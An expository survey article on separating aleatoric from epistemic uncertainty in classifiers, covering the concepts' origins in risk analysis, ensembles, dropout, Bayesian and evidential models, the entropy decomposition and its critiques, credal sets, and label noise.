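# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as a framework for adversarial, shifted and noisy inputs

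## The two kinds of uncertainty and the three threats

Statisticians, engineers and machine-learning researchers commonly divide the uncertainty of a prediction into two parts, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the outcome, and it would remain even for someone who knew the true probability of every outcome. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data should usually reduce it. Machine-learning researchers also use the distinction to sort the causes of a classifier's errors. They treat wrong or ambiguous labels as aleatoric and unfamiliar inputs as epistemic, but they disagree about how to classify inputs that an attacker has manipulated.

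A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a scan of a handwritten digit, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, here the digits 0 to 9. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in their review for physicists, *Machine Learning*, split classification into two functions. The first computes the probabilities, and the second picks the class with the highest one. The first function is a neural network trained on images, each labelled with the digit somebody says it shows. Training adjusts the network's parameters until the predicted probabilities fit the labels well on average.

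A plain classifier's probabilities must add up to one over the ten digits, so it cannot return "none of these". Training also constrains its output only for images like those in the training set. On any other image the classifier is extrapolating, and it can still assign a high probability to one digit.

### A coin, a foreign word and a digit

Someone who has seen a coin land heads 5 times in 10 tosses will put the chance of heads at 50%, and so will someone who has seen 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.16 after 10 tosses and 0.005 after 10,000, so the extra tosses remove nearly all the epistemic uncertainty about the coin. They don't reduce the aleatoric uncertainty, so the next toss is still as hard to predict as it was before.

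*Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili gives each answer a probability of 50%, just as for the coin, but can resolve the uncertainty about the word with a dictionary. The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters because the two need different remedies even when the probabilities are the same.

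Suppose a classifier predicts a label *y* from an input *x*, and the true probability of that label is *p(y | x)*. Aleatoric uncertainty is present when this probability is spread over several labels. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about *p(y | x)* itself. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two estimates jointly, points out that someone who knew *p(y | x)* exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty for that input, even if several classes had a real chance. A sloppily written digit that half of all readers would call a 1 and half a 7 has high aleatoric uncertainty however good the classifier is. A classifier trained on twenty images has high epistemic uncertainty about nearly every input, including clearly written digits.

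Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty further, into model uncertainty and approximation uncertainty. Model uncertainty is doubt about the gap between the best function that a given type of model can represent and the best possible predictor. Approximation uncertainty is doubt about the gap between the function that training produces and the best one of its type. More data of the same sort removes approximation uncertainty, but a straight-line model of a curved relationship stays wrong at any sample size. Charpentier (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data*, a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Munich, lists a badly specified model among the causes of aleatoric uncertainty instead, and both definitions are defensible.

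Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may be irrelevant to the decision if a system has to answer every time. It starts to matter when the system has other options. The system may decline to answer above some level of uncertainty, which researchers call selective prediction, or it may ask for labels on the inputs from which it would learn most. Asking for more labels wastes money if the uncertainty is aleatoric, as with a coin toss.

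### From risk analysis to machine learning

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are older than their use in machine learning. The first comes from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice, and the second from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. Risk analysts needed both words because they had to make forecasts about systems that nobody could test at full scale. *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* describes how the analysts of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an American repository for nuclear waste, treated two kinds of uncertainty separately. The first was about which disruptions might strike the site over a regulatory period of 10,000 years, and the second was the analysts' own uncertainty about many of the inputs to their model.

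Hora (1996), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in probability elicitation*, working on hazardous waste, held that the same uncertainty may count as aleatory or epistemic depending on the goals of the risk assessment. A National Academies panel on earthquake hazard questioned whether the classification was "unique and clear", and noted that separating the two rigorously took far more effort and expertise than most hazard studies could supply. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, gave the definition that later authors quote most. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. This definition depends on the modeller's prospects at least as much as on the world, and researchers still dispute whether reducibility is enough to separate the two kinds.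 Engineers continue to use the distinction. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, start by observing that the two often coexist and interact.

Machine learning researchers adopted the terms in the 2010s. Hüllermeier and Waegeman credit Senge and colleagues with explicitly using the distinction in 2014, proposing a way to quantify both kinds of uncertainty, and demonstrating it on medical decisions. The idea spread more widely through work on deep neural networks. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2025), Yarin Gal stated in 2016 that total uncertainty is the sum of the two kinds, a 2017 paper by Gal and colleagues tied each kind to a particular entropy formula, and Alex Kendall and Gal applied the scheme to computer vision the same year. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's 2021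 survey became a standard reference.

Applying this distinction to neural networks is much more demanding. The waste analysts decided for themselves whether each uncertainty was aleatoric or epistemic. A neural network has to produce a number for each kind on every input, with no analyst to sort them, and users then infer the cause of the uncertainty from those numbers.

### Three threats to a digit classifier

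The threats reach a classifier by different routes: through its labels, through a change in the inputs it meets, or through an adversary.

Label noise means that some training labels are wrong, as when an annotator types 4 for a clear 9. Label ambiguity means that informed people would label the same input differently, so it has no single correct label. Both make the training labels for similar images vary, and we can't tell from that variation alone which is the cause.

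Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model receives in use. Sometimes only the appearance of the inputs changes. For example, the post office buys a new scanner that blurs the digits, but every image still shows one of the ten digits. In other cases new classes appear, such as letters, and none of the ten available answers is right. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a distribution other than the training one. "Outlier" is a looser term for a single input that looks unlike most of the data, whatever its origin. A wildly written 4 by one of the original writers is an outlier but not OOD. A capital O is OOD, but it may not be an outlier because it can look like an ordinary zero.

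An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately to make a model err. Text can be altered this way as well as images. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce a case in which changing one unimportant word made a text classifier switch from the correct label, "negative sentiment", to "positive sentiment".

Four cases, all for the same digit classifier, make the framework's claims definite enough to check.

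| Case | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image that could be a 1 or a 7 | High | Low | Accept the limit |
| A mislabelled training image | High for similar images, if such errors are common | Low, given enough data | Relabel |
| A letter shown to the digit classifier | Sources differ | High | Collect data, or defer to a person |
| A 3 altered to pass for an 8 (**disputed**) | No agreed prediction | High on one view, low on the other | Reject it, or read it correctly as a 3 |

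The table is a hypothesis. The framework would be weakened if an estimate failed to rise when its own cause was present, or if it also rose with the other cause. Researchers call it disentanglement when each estimate responds only to its own kind of uncertainty. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on models designed to detect their own epistemic uncertainty, cites two studies from 2024 that question whether the two kinds can be cleanly separated in large networks.

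The image that could be a 1 or a 7 is the kind of input the framework fits best. Charpentier uses a similar example, a handwritten digit that could be a 0 or a 6. It should get high aleatoric uncertainty because it is ambiguous, and low epistemic uncertainty because it comes from the same distribution of handwritten digits as the training data.

For mislabelled images, the framework's prediction concerns the rate of labelling errors. If one in ten of the 7s in the training set is labelled 1, a well-fitted classifier will learn to give clean 7s about a 10% chance of being a 1. This estimate reflects the annotators' habits more than the digits. A single wrong label among thousands barely changes it, so a high aleatoric estimate can at best suggest which labels to check. If checking finds the errors, relabelling reduces uncertainty that the framework classes as irreducible.

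Everyone expects epistemic uncertainty to rise for the letter. The effect on aleatoric uncertainty is less settled than summaries of the framework suggest. Kendall and Gal wrote that aleatoric uncertainty "does not increase for out-of-data examples", a remark that Bickford Smith and colleagues quote as misleading. Charpentier's classifier is designed so that its aleatoric estimate does increase. Far from the training data, it assigns equal probabilities to all classes, and since he measures aleatoric uncertainty by the spread of those probabilities, the estimate reaches its maximum. Equal probabilities for all ten digits seem a sensible output for a letter. But with this design, only the epistemic estimate can distinguish an ambiguous digit from an input that isn't a digit, because the aleatoric estimate can be high for both.

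### How the estimates ought to behave

Charpentier's thesis is useful here because it sets out in advance what good estimates should do, including under perturbation. For classifiers, his expectations come to roughly this:

- Near training data of a single class, overall uncertainty should be low. Where classes overlap, aleatoric uncertainty should be high and epistemic uncertainty low.
- Epistemic uncertainty should fall as training data accumulate and be high for OOD inputs.
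- Predictions with low uncertainty should be right more often than predictions with high uncertainty.
- When the data shift but still have valid labels, accuracy should hold up while uncertainty rises, so that a warning comes before the model breaks.
- Uncertainty should still separate familiar from OOD inputs after an attacker has slightly perturbed either of them.

He uses the term "desiderata", and numbers them, only for two other settings. One is the classification of nodes in a network, such as papers linked by citations. Without links, a node should get higher uncertainty the more its features differ from the training features. With links, its epistemic uncertainty should fall if its neighbours' epistemic uncertainty is low, and its aleatoric uncertainty should rise if its neighbours' predictions are uncertain or conflict. The other setting is reinforcement learning, where an agent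 learns by acting and collecting rewards. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) first published the four desiderata for this setting. An agent's epistemic uncertainty should fall the longer it trains in one environment and be greater in very different ones. An agent that chooses actions by sampling from its epistemic uncertainty should also learn from fewer samples, and generalise better, than one that samples from its aleatoric uncertainty.

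Charpentier deliberately kept these statements informal so that they would apply to any model. As a result, "high" and "very different" have no fixed meaning until an experimenter defines them.

The usual measure of detection is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases flagged against the share of negative cases flagged as the alarm threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, if an epistemic uncertainty estimate is used to detect letters among digits, an AUROC of 0.9 means that a random letter scores higher than a random digit nine times in ten. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Charpentier favours measures of this sort because they do not depend on a single threshold, though anyone who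 uses the detector will still have to choose one.

His thesis contains two conflicting views of the altered 3. He asks whether a model should flag adversarial inputs as uncertain or resist them, and argues for resistance. A person usually sees no difference between the altered image and the original, and the change is too small to carry meaning, so a model that classifies the 3 correctly has no reason to become less certain. Yet when he tests whether uncertainty can reveal attacks, he expects adversarial examples to receive higher uncertainty because they do not come from the natural data distribution, and larger perturbations to be easier to detect. The same conflict arises for unfamiliar inputs close to the training data, where he grants that a model might reasonably either ignore the difference or report it.

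On both views, a classifier that reads the altered image as an 8 with low uncertainty has failed. The views disagree about a classifier that still reads it as a 3 with low uncertainty. This is the desired result if the goal is to resist the alteration, but it counts as a miss if the goal is to detect it.

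## Computing the two quantities from a model's predictions

One set of class probabilities is not enough to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The digit classifier can give 50% to a 1 and 50% to a 7 either because the image is ambiguous or because there were too few training examples. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) assigns zero epistemic uncertainty to a classifier that outputs only one set of probabilities, because a single distribution does not express any uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Most methods therefore start from several sets of probabilities for the same input, each from a model that fits the training data reasonably well.

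Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, distinguish three levels. Level 0 holds the labels, such as "7". Level 1 holds probabilities over labels, such as 50% for a 1 and 50% for a 7. Level 2 holds a distribution over those probabilities, called a second-order distribution, which describes how plausible 50/50 is compared with, say, 90/10. With two classes, it is a curve over a single number, the probability of the first class. For a coin, the curve is flat before any tosses and has a narrow peak at 0.5 after 10,000 tosses that come up heads about half the time.

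### Where the predictions come from

A deep ensemble is the most direct way to get several predictions for the same input. Researchers train M networks separately on the same task, run each one on the same image, and collect M sets of probabilities. The networks start from different random parameters and process the training images in different orders, so they learn different functions. The labels push them towards the same answer on images like the training ones. Nothing pushes them towards agreement on other images, so researchers hope they will disagree there. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, point out that expecting this disagreement is an assumption about the training procedure.

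Each extra ensemble member requires a full training run, so M is usually between five and ten. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) warn in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that so few samples will miss the less likely regions of the second-order distribution, and that this affects the epistemic estimate most.

The amount of disagreement also depends on choices that have little to do with how informative the training data are about an input. *JUCAL* lists several. Ensemble members are more diverse when each is trained on its own random resample of the data than when all are trained on the full data set. Batch size, learning rate and regularisation strength also affect diversity, but practitioners usually set them without considering it. *JUCAL* therefore adjusts the trained ensemble with two constants, both chosen using held-out labelled data. One softens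 or sharpens each member's probabilities, and the other increases or reduces the disagreement between members.

Monte Carlo dropout produces varied predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random set of units at each step, and engineers normally disable it once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run the same image through the network many times, with a new random set of units switched off on each pass. This needs only one training run, but all the passes share one set of trained parameters, and the researcher picks the dropout rate, which affects how much the predictions vary. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) used 50 passes for dropout and ten networks for an ensemble.

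Bayesian networks have the clearest justification. The researcher begins with a prior, a distribution over all possible settings of the network's parameters, and Bayes' theorem turns it into a posterior that gives more weight to settings that explain the data well. Each draw from the posterior is a complete network with its own prediction. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, describe two ways of doing so with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over parameters:

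- The Laplace approximation centres the Gaussian on the parameters that ordinary training found. Its width in each direction comes from the curvature of the training objective, so a parameter that can move a long way without spoiling the fit gets a wide spread. Practitioners often apply it to the last layer only.
- Stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian (SWAG) saves snapshots of the parameters during training and fits the Gaussian to the snapshots.

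Many researchers also regard deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout as rough ways of sampling from a posterior.

An evidential model is a single network that outputs the second-order distribution in one pass, so it needs no sampling. The output is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number per class. Dividing a class's number by the sum of all of them gives the average probability of that class, and the larger the sum, the narrower the distribution. With two classes, (1, 1) gives the flat curve and (50, 50) gives a narrow peak around 0.5. Researchers call these numbers pseudo-counts or evidence because they behave like counts of imaginary observations.

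Evidential models obtain the counts in different ways. Some are also trained on OOD inputs, with a flat distribution as the target. Charpentier's posterior network instead starts with equal counts for every class and adds to each in proportion to the estimated density of that class's training data near the input. It adds almost nothing far from the training data, so his digit classifier assigns nearly equal probabilities to all ten digits when the input is a letter.

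### Predicting the noise, or measuring the distance

Some models estimate aleatoric uncertainty as a separate output. The approach began in regression, where the outcome is a number. A network with two output heads predicts a mean with one and a variance with the other, and the variance learns how noisy the outcome is around that input. De Jong and colleagues describe how Kendall and Gal's 2017 method carries this over to classes, using logits, the raw scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities:

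1. For each class, one head predicts the mean of the logit and the other predicts its variance.
2. The researcher repeats the prediction T times, with dropout or with an ensemble, and gets T means and T variances.
3. The average of the T variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the T means is the epistemic part.
4. To turn the aleatoric part into a single number, the program draws random logits around the average mean with the aleatoric variance, converts each draw into probabilities, averages them and takes the entropy, a measure of spread. It then does the same with the epistemic variance.

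Because both entropies in the last step start from the same mean logits, an ambiguous image can get a high epistemic score even when every repetition gives the same prediction. For example, if every repetition gives two classes exactly equal logits, the epistemic variance is zero, but the probabilities are still 50/50 and the "epistemic" entropy is at its maximum.

Distance-based methods replace the second-order distribution with a measure of how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Features are the internal numbers that the network computes just before its class scores. Mucsányi and colleagues describe three versions. Deterministic uncertainty quantification learns a centre for each class and scores an input by its closeness to the centres. The Mahalanobis method fits Gaussians to the features of a trained network. Deep deterministic uncertainty also fits a density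 to the features, but it trains the network with spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input. Without such a constraint, a network may give a letter and a digit nearly the same features, so the distance between features could not separate them.

Deep deterministic uncertainty uses low feature density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the softmax probabilities as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. It needs only one network and one forward pass. The two scores have different units, so they can't be added to get total uncertainty. Low density also indicates epistemic uncertainty only if the model tends to predict poorly on inputs with unfamiliar features.

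### The entropy identity

For every other method that supplies a set of predictions, the standard calculation uses entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities *p* is

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the classes. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin has 1, and ten equally likely digits have 3.32, the maximum for ten classes.

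Given M predictions for one input, the calculation has three steps:

1. Average the M sets of probabilities and take the entropy of the average. This is the predictive entropy, the measure of total uncertainty.
2. Take the entropy of each prediction separately and average the M results. This is the expected entropy, the aleatoric measure.
3. Subtract the second number from the first. The remainder is the mutual information, the epistemic measure.

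Hence the identity

**predictive entropy = expected entropy + mutual information.**

With a single model fixed, there is no doubt about which probabilities to use, so any remaining entropy comes from the outcome. Step 2 averages this entropy over all the models because nobody knows which one is right. Step 3 never gives a negative number, because averaging different distributions flattens them. It gives zero only if all the predictions are identical.

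The mutual information also equals the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from each member's prediction to the ensemble's average prediction. The KL divergence from *p* to *q*, Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)], measures how badly *q* approximates *p*, so the mutual information measures how much the members' predictions differ from their mean.

The name "mutual information" comes from a third interpretation. If we pick a member at random and draw a label from its probabilities, the mutual information is the number of bits that knowing the member would reveal about the label. It is also the number of bits that knowing the label would reveal about the member. Wimmer and colleagues note that Houlsby and colleagues, who proposed the decomposition in 2011, wanted the second of these. They were choosing which inputs to label to learn the most about the model, and the same quantity was only later used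 to measure uncertainty about a prediction.

Variance splits in the same way. By the law of total variance, the variance of an outcome equals the average of the variances under each model plus the variance of the models' means. For two classes coded 0 and 1, a model that gives class 1 probability *p* has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). The aleatoric part is then the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the models, and the epistemic part is the variance of *p* across them. Detectors of adversarial examples sometimes use the epistemic part to approximate the mutual information with less computation.

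### Two members and two classes

An ensemble of two networks and a problem with two classes are enough to show how the numbers behave.

| Member A | Member B | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) | Variance version: total = aleatoric + epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.25 = 0.01 + 0.24 |
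| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.01 = 0.01 + 0 |

The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in each of the first two rows, so a user who sees only the average can't distinguish them. *JUCAL* compares the two rows to two groups of doctors. In the first group, all the doctors are too unsure to make a diagnosis, and in the second, they confidently make contradictory diagnoses. A patient might reasonably accept the first group's uncertainty but ask for further tests after hearing from the second group.

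In the second row, each member's entropy is 0.08 bits, since −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits. Knowing which of the two members produced a label would nearly determine the label.

The last row matters most for safety. All three numbers are low, and they are the same whether the two networks are right or wrong. The calculation uses only the predictions, not the true label or any record of how much training data lay near the input, so a confident error shared by all the members gives the same numbers as an equally confident correct answer. For example, two networks with the same design and training data may both read a capital O as a zero, and an attacker who alters a 3 to fool one network may fool the other too.

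Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, call these cases "unknown unknowns" and argue that an ensemble measures disagreement among the hypotheses it contains, not ignorance about hypotheses it lacks. Adding members helps only if some of them avoid the error. A distance-based score is more likely to flag the capital O, unless the network has given it the features of a zero.

### How high the epistemic number can go

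With M equally weighted members, the mutual information cannot exceed log₂ M bits, which is 1 bit for two members, 2.32 for five and 3.32 for ten. This is because the mutual information measures how much the label reveals about which member produced it, and identifying one of M equally likely members takes only log₂ M bits. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) also treats the member as a hidden index to bound the entropy of a mixture.

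The limit matters only when there are more classes than ensemble members. With two classes, the total can't exceed 1 bit anyway. A classifier for 1,000 kinds of object has a maximum predictive entropy of 9.97 bits, but with five members the mutual information can't exceed 2.32 bits, however strange the input. It reaches that value when each member names a different object with certainty. Aldomà and colleagues conclude that the epistemic signal saturates, so different degrees of distribution shift may produce similar values. This is a real defect in principle, but in practice other factors may keep the values low first. Wimmer and colleagues found very low epistemic values throughout when they used ensembles of ten on problems with ten classes or fewer, where the ensemble size doesn't lower the maximum already set by the number of classes.

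The aleatoric and epistemic estimates also constrain each other, because they add up to a total that can't exceed log₂ K for K classes. An aleatoric value of *a* leaves at most log₂ K − *a* for the epistemic part, so the epistemic estimate must be zero when the aleatoric estimate is at its maximum. An image that is both badly smudged and unlike anything in the training set should score high on both, but the two estimates can't both be close to log₂ K.

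Wimmer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a learner that has seen no data. It has no information about the probability of either class, so its total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both are measured on the same scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, even if the outcome is in fact a coin toss. They suggest that even with ideal measures, this difference would be at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. The bound should rise towards the true value as data accumulate.

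### Conflict and ignorance

The entropy measures also fall short of this ideal. Wimmer and colleagues list properties that a sound measure should have and show with two-class examples that mutual information lacks several of them. The flat second-order distribution is the usual way to represent knowing nothing, yet the identity splits its 1 bit of total uncertainty into 0.72 aleatoric and only 0.28 epistemic. The epistemic measure reaches 1 bit only for a distribution that puts half its weight on "certainly the first class" and half on "certainly the second", which rules out every intermediate probability and so represents a good deal of knowledge.

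Shifting a distribution without changing its width also changes the epistemic value. A learner who considers every probability between 0.3 and 0.7 equally plausible gets a value of 0.04 bits. For the equally wide range from 0.45 to 0.85, the value is 0.08 bits. Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics but dispute the interpretation. They argue that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, whereas epistemic uncertainty is supposed to mean ignorance.

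They also object to the aleatoric measure. Expected entropy averages over models that may all be wrong, so it can lie above or below the true aleatoric uncertainty, and nobody can tell which without knowing the true value. To test this, they trained deep ensembles and Laplace approximations on increasing shares, from 1% to 100%, of two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). More data should not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but in three of the four combinations of method and dataset, the estimate started high and fell as the training data grew.

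In another experiment, they trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. With the Laplace approximation, almost all of the increase in uncertainty was epistemic, as expected under the framework. With the deep ensemble, both parts increased. The formula was the same but the predictions came from different methods, so a user who inferred the cause of the uncertainty from the results would have reached a different conclusion with each method.

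### Comparing members in pairs, or keeping the whole range

One proposal keeps the second-order distribution and the aleatoric measure but changes the epistemic measure. In *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) attribute the problem to the average prediction. Mutual information compares each member with the average, as if the average were correct. But in the second row of the table the average is (0.5, 0.5), which neither member predicts. Their proposed measure instead compares every member with every other member and averages the KL divergences over all pairs.

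In that row the pairwise measure is 3.25 bits, if the pairs include each member with itself. Of this, 0.92 bits is the mutual information, and the other 2.33 is the average divergence in the opposite direction, from the ensemble's mean to each member. Neither log₂ M nor log₂ K limits the pairwise measure, so it avoids the saturation. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it detected unfamiliar images somewhat better than mutual information did in most of the reported comparisons.

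A drawback is that the measure can become infinite when one member gives a class a probability of zero and another does not, so a single overconfident member can dominate the result. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, place both measures in a family of nine, each defined by which model makes the prediction and what stands in for the unknown true model. They found that only a comparison with the averaged prediction guarantees finite values.

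Pairwise comparison does not fully remove the trade-off with aleatoric uncertainty either. Expected entropy reaches its maximum only when every member gives all classes equal probabilities. The members then agree, so the pairwise measure, like any measure of disagreement among predictions, is zero.

The other proposal changes the representation to a credal set, a closed, convex set of probability distributions that the learner considers possible but does not weight by plausibility. *probly*, a software package for uncertainty methods (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), includes both credal sets and second-order distributions among its representations. One simple way to build a credal set from an ensemble is to record the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class. For two classes this is an interval, and its width can serve as the epistemic measure. In the table, the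 members that contradict each other range from 0.01 to 0.99, a width of 0.98, and the width is zero in both other rows.

Using interval width to measure epistemic uncertainty avoids two of the faults that Wimmer and colleagues found. Complete ignorance, represented by the interval from 0 to 1, gets the highest possible value, and shifting an interval from 0.3–0.7 to 0.45–0.85 leaves its width at 0.4. Another method takes the highest entropy in the set as total uncertainty, the lowest as aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference as epistemic uncertainty.

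The computation gets harder as the number of classes grows. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) explains that one established measure, the generalised Hartley measure, requires a calculation over all subsets of the classes. A hundred classes have about 10³⁰ subsets. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that needs less computation, based on distances between probability distributions. With two classes it gives the same results as established measures, and it extends them to any number of classes.

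Because credal sets don't weight their members, one badly trained member can widen the range as much as real ignorance would. Neither proposal helps with the last row of the table, where the predictions are identical and so both the pairwise divergence and the width of the interval are zero.

### The case against evidential models

Evidential models require less computation than an ensemble, but they have to learn their epistemic uncertainty from the training labels. Bengs and colleagues argue that the labels do not contain the necessary information. Ordinary classifiers can learn probabilities because some loss functions, the penalties that training minimises, are lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. The second-order distribution has no true version to learn, because a coin's probability of heads, for example, is a fixed number, and the distribution over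 it describes only what the learner knows.

Several evidential models minimise the loss averaged over the probabilities in their second-order distribution. Suppose a coin has landed heads in half of its tosses. With the logarithmic loss, a model that puts all its weight on a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit per toss. A model with a flat distribution averages 1.44 bits, because it also puts weight on probabilities that fit the tosses badly. The difference per toss is the same after 10 tosses as after 10,000. For the usual loss functions, Bengs and colleagues prove that the best distribution is always a single point, so the model never reports any epistemic uncertainty.

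Developers prevent this with a regulariser, a second penalty for departing from a flat distribution, multiplied by a constant λ. Bengs and colleagues require the reported uncertainty to fall as data accumulate and to vanish in the limit. They prove that the first requirement fails if λ is too small and the second if λ is too large. They concede that there may be values in between to which neither theorem applies.

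In their simulation of a fair coin, uncertainty could range from 0 for a single point to 9.97 for a flat distribution. With a tiny λ, it was zero after ten tosses. With λ = 1, it fell from 9.6 after ten tosses to 3.2 after 100,000, and with λ = 10 it was still 4.9 after 100,000. A coin with a 5% chance of heads gave almost the same values. The estimate therefore responded to the amount of data, but its level depended heavily on λ, a constant the developer chose.

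Shen and colleagues found an error in these proofs about the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point. They reach a similar conclusion with a different argument that covers a wide class of models, including Charpentier's posterior network. They show that several seemingly different training objectives are equivalent, and that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, all lead to the same Dirichlet distribution. Its count for each class is the starting count plus 1/λ times the class's true probability. This formula does not include the number of training examples.

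For example, an image might be equally likely to be a 1 or a 7, with those the only classes and starting counts of (1, 1). With λ = 1, the ideal counts are (1.5, 1.5), and the entropy identity gives 0.80 bits of aleatoric and 0.20 bits of epistemic uncertainty. With λ = 0.01, the ideal counts are (51, 51), and the two values are 0.99 and 0.01 bits. Both cases describe the same image and assume unlimited training data, so the epistemic part should be zero in each. When Shen and colleagues trained such models on increasingly large data sets, accuracy rose but the epistemic estimate stayed almost constant.

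They nevertheless accept that evidential models can be good at detecting OOD inputs. They attribute this to training, which makes the sum of the counts large for familiar inputs and, in some versions, explicitly makes it small for OOD ones. Another kind of detector, which assigns each input an "energy" computed from the logits, learns nearly the same thing without a Dirichlet distribution. They argue that the way to get a meaningful epistemic estimate is to use several models again. In their version, the developer trains networks on different random subsets of the data, then trains one evidential model to reproduce the spread of the networks' predictions. This makes prediction fast again, but training takes as much compute as training an ensemble.

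In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) drew 100 new training sets from a known source, trained an ordinary network on each, and took the spread of the predictions as the epistemic uncertainty that an evidential model should report. The evidential models' estimates differed substantially from this reference, whatever the value of λ. They argue that the regulariser sets an "uncertainty budget" for the training data as a whole, and that the size of this budget is unrelated to how much a new data set would change the prediction.

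The same paper contains the best defence of these models, which is that detecting OOD inputs requires only that unfamiliar inputs score higher than familiar ones. This ranking can be right even if every value is wrong. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the technique to search-engine clicks, openly takes this position and treats the evidential output as a useful heuristic. It uses a regulariser and early stopping to keep the distribution from shrinking to a point.

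This defence applies to comparisons between inputs to one trained model. It does not justify trusting a fixed threshold in bits, or a comparison between two models with different values of λ. The quality of the rankings has to be tested by experiment, and the benchmark results are mixed. Mucsányi and colleagues found evidential models unusually good at predicting which of their own answers were wrong, while Hofman and colleagues found them among the worst at detecting OOD images.

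## Noisy and ambiguous labels

The entropy formulas treat the training labels as correct, although a person or a program recorded each one, often in a hurry.

### Ambiguous images and wrong labels

Label ambiguity and label noise are often hard to tell apart. In the 2026 lecture *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, Gala describes a spectrum from labels everyone would accept, through valid alternatives and understandable mistakes, to labels nobody could justify.

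Blur and cropping can remove the information an annotator needs. An annotator may also lack expertise or click the wrong button. Sometimes the classes themselves overlap, as with ImageNet's separate classes "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Labels also depend on how the question is asked. Annotators who pick out all the images of a given class disagree substantially with annotators who choose the class of a given image.

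Gala cites a check of Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of skin photographs, in which a dermatologist reviewed 504 images and judged 3.4% to be wrongly labelled. Another 19.2% were only potentially diagnostic of the labelled condition, and 6.3% merely resembled it. Unclear images outnumbered wrong labels by more than seven to one in this sample.

Some inputs don't belong to any of the available classes. If a digit training set contains a few letters, annotators have to label each letter as a digit. Researchers call this open-set label noise.

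### How noise changes the probabilities

Researchers usually describe label noise with one of three models:

- Under uniform (or symmetric) noise, every image is equally likely to get a wrong label, and the wrong label is equally likely to be any other class.
- Under class-dependent noise, the error rates depend on the true class. Annotators might type 1 for a 7 more often than for an 8.
- Under input-dependent noise, they also depend on the image. A smudged 7 is more likely to get a wrong label than a neat one.

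Uniform noise is the easiest to simulate. According to Gala, it is also generally the least harmful and the least realistic.

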